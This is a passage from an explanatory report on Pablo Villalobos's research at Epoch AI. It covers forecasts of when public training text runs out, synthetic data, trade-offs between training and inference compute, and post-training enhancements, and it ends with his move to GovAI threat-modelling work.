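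Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more basic disagreement. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through the eyes than a language model gets from its text. If models could learn from video as well as children learn from seeing, 30 tokens a second might be far too low.

Others proposed using scientific data, such as genomes and astronomical observations. Villalobos told Jones that there seemed to be some transfer of learning between types of data, but added, "I'm not very hopeful about that approach."

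### Making data, or needing less of it

Villalobos was more optimistic about synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves. The usual worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' raw output get steadily worse. In an interview for heise online's *AI training with synthetic data*, Villalobos compared this to a student grading their own exam. A better procedure would be to have many copies of a model write, criticise and revise a text, and to keep only the best results. Villalobos doubted that collapse would be a major obstacle in practice, though avoiding it would take a lot of work.

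As evidence, Villalobos cited AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned to prove theorems. Both are weak support for the general case because a program can check who won a game or whether a proof is valid. No program can check a book review that way, and a book review was Villalobos's example of a text that models might improve. The 2024 study made the more careful claim that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

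Better algorithms could also reduce the need for data. The compute required for a given level of performance had been falling by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, partly because algorithms were using data more efficiently. Villalobos and colleagues thought this might be enough to offset the exhaustion of text, but they did not know how much of the improvement to count as data efficiency.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets feedback on the results, provides another source of training data because the model learns from its own attempts. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months before Jones's article. Villalobos expected that models able to "think by themselves" and interact with the real world would advance the state of the art.

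### Running out of text without stopping

Even if none of these alternatives worked, progress would not stop on the day developers had used all the text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's error shows why:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error no model can avoid, and the other letters except N and D are constants fitted to experiments. Once D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking, but a developer can still shrink the middle term by adding parameters, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculated that with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. This would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute and allow another three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau.

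Villalobos and colleagues expected companies to put more money into alternatives as data became scarce, and they expected those efforts to succeed. Their co-author Tamay Besiroglu sounded more worried in the Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024). He called the shortage "a serious bottleneck" because scaling had probably been the most important way of improving models.

Press coverage tended to blur these distinctions. *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage quoted by Digital Scholarship, reported that the 2022 paper predicted typical training data might run out "as early as 2026". But 2026 was the late end of the forecast for high-quality text, and both medians were in 2024. O'Brien (2024) used the same phrase in a headline, correctly, because 2026 was by then the early end of the forecast. Jones wrote that AI was likely to run out of training data in about four years, but the forecast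 covered only public text.

Villalobos was fairly relaxed about the consequences. Villalobos told Jones that nobody at the large AI companies seemed to be panicking, "Or at least they don't e-mail me if they are." When heise online asked whether comparing "peak data" with peak oil was an exaggeration, Villalobos granted that it might sound dramatic and described what was coming as a transition to new sources of knowledge.

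### The forecast since 2024

The forecast window has opened as of December 2026, but it is unclear whether any developer has used the whole stock. In spring 2025 Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Both datasets were ahead of the trend, since growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion in 2024 would have given about 24 trillion in 2025. They were still far below 300 trillion, and they were not purely human text because Meta's included images and video and Alibaba's included synthetic data.

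Some public statements that AI has run out of data look premature. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI had already exhausted all human data for training, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world had reached "peak data". By Epoch's estimates, the largest disclosed datasets would have had to grow several times over before using up the available data.

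At newer growth rates, full use would come towards the early end of the window. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, says datasets had recently grown 2.7 times a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 would grow to 300 trillion in late 2027. At the 3.7 times a year that Epoch reports alongside its list of language models, it would reach that size around the start of 2027.

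Compute is also close to the projected path. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold each year from 10^27, it will reach 5 × 10^28 in about two and a half years, in early 2029 instead of the projected 2028.

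The amount of text a model used can't be determined from its training compute alone. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would use only about 58 trillion tokens. But a model with about 400 billion parameters, trained on nearly 50 times as many tokens per parameter, could use 400 trillion tokens with the same compute. If much of the compute went into reinforcement learning, the model may have needed less human text than either figure.

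That last possibility departs most from the 2024 forecast, which assumed that developers would use more text as they used more compute. According to Epoch figures cited by the publication Transformer, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reasoning models have nevertheless improved faster than the models before them. *AI in 2030* concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole will not, because developers can use compute to generate data for reasoning training. The supply of human data could then grow much more slowly without slowing the growth of compute, and developers might take longer to use up the stock than Villalobos and colleagues expected.

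## What Villalobos worked on next, and where Epoch's agenda went

Villalobos helped shape Epoch's agenda on data by leading its papers on the subject, as first author of both forecasts of when text would run out. He probably started this line of research too, since his study of dataset sizes with Anson Ho came before the forecasts, and he posted both the study and the first forecast on LessWrong under his own name. Someone else at Epoch may still have suggested the subject.

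There is less evidence that Villalobos decided what came next. None of Epoch's projects for 2023 was a further study of the data stock, although its report on 2022 had listed data as one of six groups of key findings and the forecast had drawn wide press coverage. The projects were a model of AI takeoff (how fast AI would go from useful to transformative), projections of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), a timelines model, work on fine-tuning, a study of economic bottlenecks, and the database. Villalobos may have wanted another data study and been overruled, or he may have preferred to move on.

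His own 2023 work fits that list fairly well. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos (2023) examined the hypothesis that the compute needed to learn a task grows with the length of its feedback loop, which is under a second for balancing a pole and months or years for running a company. The hypothesis bears on timelines models such as Ajeya Cotra's. He tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use it in practice, because the length of a task's feedback loop is hard to measure and a model can learn much of a long task from shorter ones.

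### Trading training compute for inference

In July 2023 Villalobos and a co-author, Atkinson, published a study of the trade-off between training compute and inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. They asked how much of one a developer could save by spending more of the other, with performance held constant. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each technique can stretch the trade-off:

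| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| Searching ahead through possible moves, as game-playing programs do | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Pruning (removing parameters from a model) | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Sampling many answers that are expensive to check | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs |
| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

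The last row covers tasks such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests. A model can produce a huge number of attempts and keep one that works, which cuts training compute by a factor of 1,000 but multiplies inference compute by a million. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and about 3 × 10^11 to produce one token, so even a million times the usual compute per token is a millionth of the training compute. It would still be far too expensive for a service with millions of users.

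As a rule of thumb for most tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that each technique could reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. They expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

This complicates any forecast that dates a capability by the size of the largest training run. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that extra inference compute could sometimes let a model match one trained with 100 times more compute. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, training compute takes more than three years to grow that much. So a forecast based on training compute alone could be about right on when a capability becomes cheap, but date its first demonstration three years too late.

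They also expected companies to keep inference costs down in widely used models, so the more capable versions, which use more inference compute, would not be available at scale. That prediction held up less well, as OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which depends on extra inference compute, little more than a year later.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rule of thumb on newer models. On a test of difficult science questions, one group of models reached a given score with about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is only about 1.2. Both figures are consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate. Because a smaller model uses less compute per token, the increase in inference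 compute was probably smaller than the increase in tokens. Returns did level off, and models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so training compute still matters for a forecast but is no longer sufficient.

Epoch took up this work. In the article on allocating compute, Epoch AI asked how a company should divide its compute between training (T) and inference (I). Suppose that spending β OOMs more on training saves α OOMs of inference. At the cheapest division, a small shift in either direction leaves the total unchanged, which requires αI = βT. The share for training is then

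T/(T + I) = α/(α + β)

If training and inference compute trade off one for one proportionally, a company should spend equal amounts on each. Suppose it spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If it spends ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on inference, it gets the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. The article cites Villalobos and Atkinson by name and relies on their table, which is good evidence that Villalobos started a line of work his colleagues continued.

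### Improving a model after training

The other substantial paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, appeared in December 2023. It studied "post-training enhancements", such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. Villalobos was third of four authors, after Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Jean-Stanislas Denain, then at UC Berkeley, so he may not have led the work.

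Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare enhancements, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of such a model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the improved score without it.
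4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments of their own and often had only enough data for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Some of their other estimates:

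| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
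| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5, but the figure of 3,900 in the InstructGPT row applies to only one kind of task. The model was not generally as capable as one trained with 3,900 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual estimates and more in the general pattern. The pattern may also be too favourable, since they took their cases from published papers, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work.

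If training compute grows fourfold each year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth and a gain of 20 about 26 months. If the gain were fixed, a forecaster could correct for it by moving every date earlier, but it changes as researchers find new enhancements and combine them, and a database of training runs doesn't record it. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how the gains would change as models grew or how large they would be in combination.

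They also concluded that many more people could improve a powerful model than could train one, because fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to allow for later improvements.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos applied similar reasoning to law. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used training compute thresholds to pick out models for closer oversight. A developer could stay below a threshold by using techniques that improve a model's capabilities with little training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed ways to account for these techniques.

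### Data as one constraint among four

Epoch returned to data in August 2024, two months after the revised forecast, this time as one of four constraints on AI scaling. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade. Longterm Wiki's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, which preserves the report's header, lists the authors as Sevilla, Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Villalobos and Ege Erdil. Villalobos is sixth of seven, which is weak evidence of influence over the report as a whole.

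| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 | Epoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP | likely to bind first |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP | next most binding |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | most uncertain |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in each step of training) | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP | distant |

They concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that fourfold annual growth would produce, would probably be feasible. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They expected better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training to make it 24 times more power-efficient, so it would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The trend has held so far. The largest runs in August 2024 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and fourfold annual growth from there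 gives about 9 × 10^26 by September 2026, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra.

That conclusion depended on data more than data's rank behind power and chips suggests. Epoch AI estimated that all the text on the indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, would support a training run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the size of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the larger run needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch expected images and video to provide much of the difference. Its central guess was that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, but for images it considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. If models learn little from video, data could become a constraint before chips do.

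Epoch left synthetic data out of these estimates but used the 2023 work on enhancements to calculate how much compute it would take to generate. Step-by-step reasoning had improved models about as much as ten times the training compute would, in exchange for ten times the inference compute. By reasoning this way, a model could therefore write text good enough to train a successor with ten times its own training compute. If the older model has N parameters and D training tokens, the compute-optimal successor has √10 times as many of each, so training it takes 6 × (√10)N × (√10)D = 60ND operations. The older model uses 2N operations per token, multiplied by ten for the reasoning, so writing the successor's (√10)D tokens takes about 63ND. Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it.

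Under those assumptions, a shortage of data would double the compute needed without stopping progress. Epoch called this very speculative, since nobody had yet shown that it worked for training frontier models from scratch. Epoch's *AI in 2030* listed investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons for a departure from trend, but did not include a shortage of data.

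### Villalobos's move and Epoch in 2026

By 2025 Epoch had carried out much of the modelling half of its original agenda without Villalobos in a leading role. In March 2025 it published GATE, a model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Its nine authors include four of Epoch's founding members (Besiroglu, Roldán, Ho and Sevilla) but not Villalobos. That June Sevilla, as director, published an explanation of how Epoch decides its priorities. Villalobos may have had informal influence on those priorities, but the public record links them to Sevilla.

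Villalobos is now a Research Scholar at GovAI, which says he focuses on threat modelling. GovAI gives no exact start date, but he seems to have joined in 2026. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not include him among the eleven Research Scholars who arrived in 2025. He had left Epoch AI by March 2026, when its staff list no longer included him, and he appears on GovAI's *Team* page in November.

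In 2025, GovAI set up a team for threat modelling, which means working out how AI could lead to a particular harm and how likely that harm is. In one of its studies, Luca Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Villalobos's profile lists no publications from GovAI, so it is not yet clear which threats he works on.

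Of the seven founding members, Sevilla, Ho and Roldán were still on Epoch's staff list in March 2026. Heim is at RAND and is an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

Epoch still measures inputs, but it now spends much of its effort on what models can do, where the computing power is and how people use AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

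Other projects concern the economics of AI. David Roodman and Luke Emberson estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 47% a quarter for three years, or about 13-fold a year (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ho and Cheryl Wu, a Research Scholar at GovAI, found that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

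None of the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Publications*, dated 30 October to 18 November 2026, is about the supply of training data, but inference is prominent. Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Villalobos had worked on inference at Epoch three years earlier, but the new estimates measure chips, not the trade-off he studied, and nothing in the list connects them to his work.
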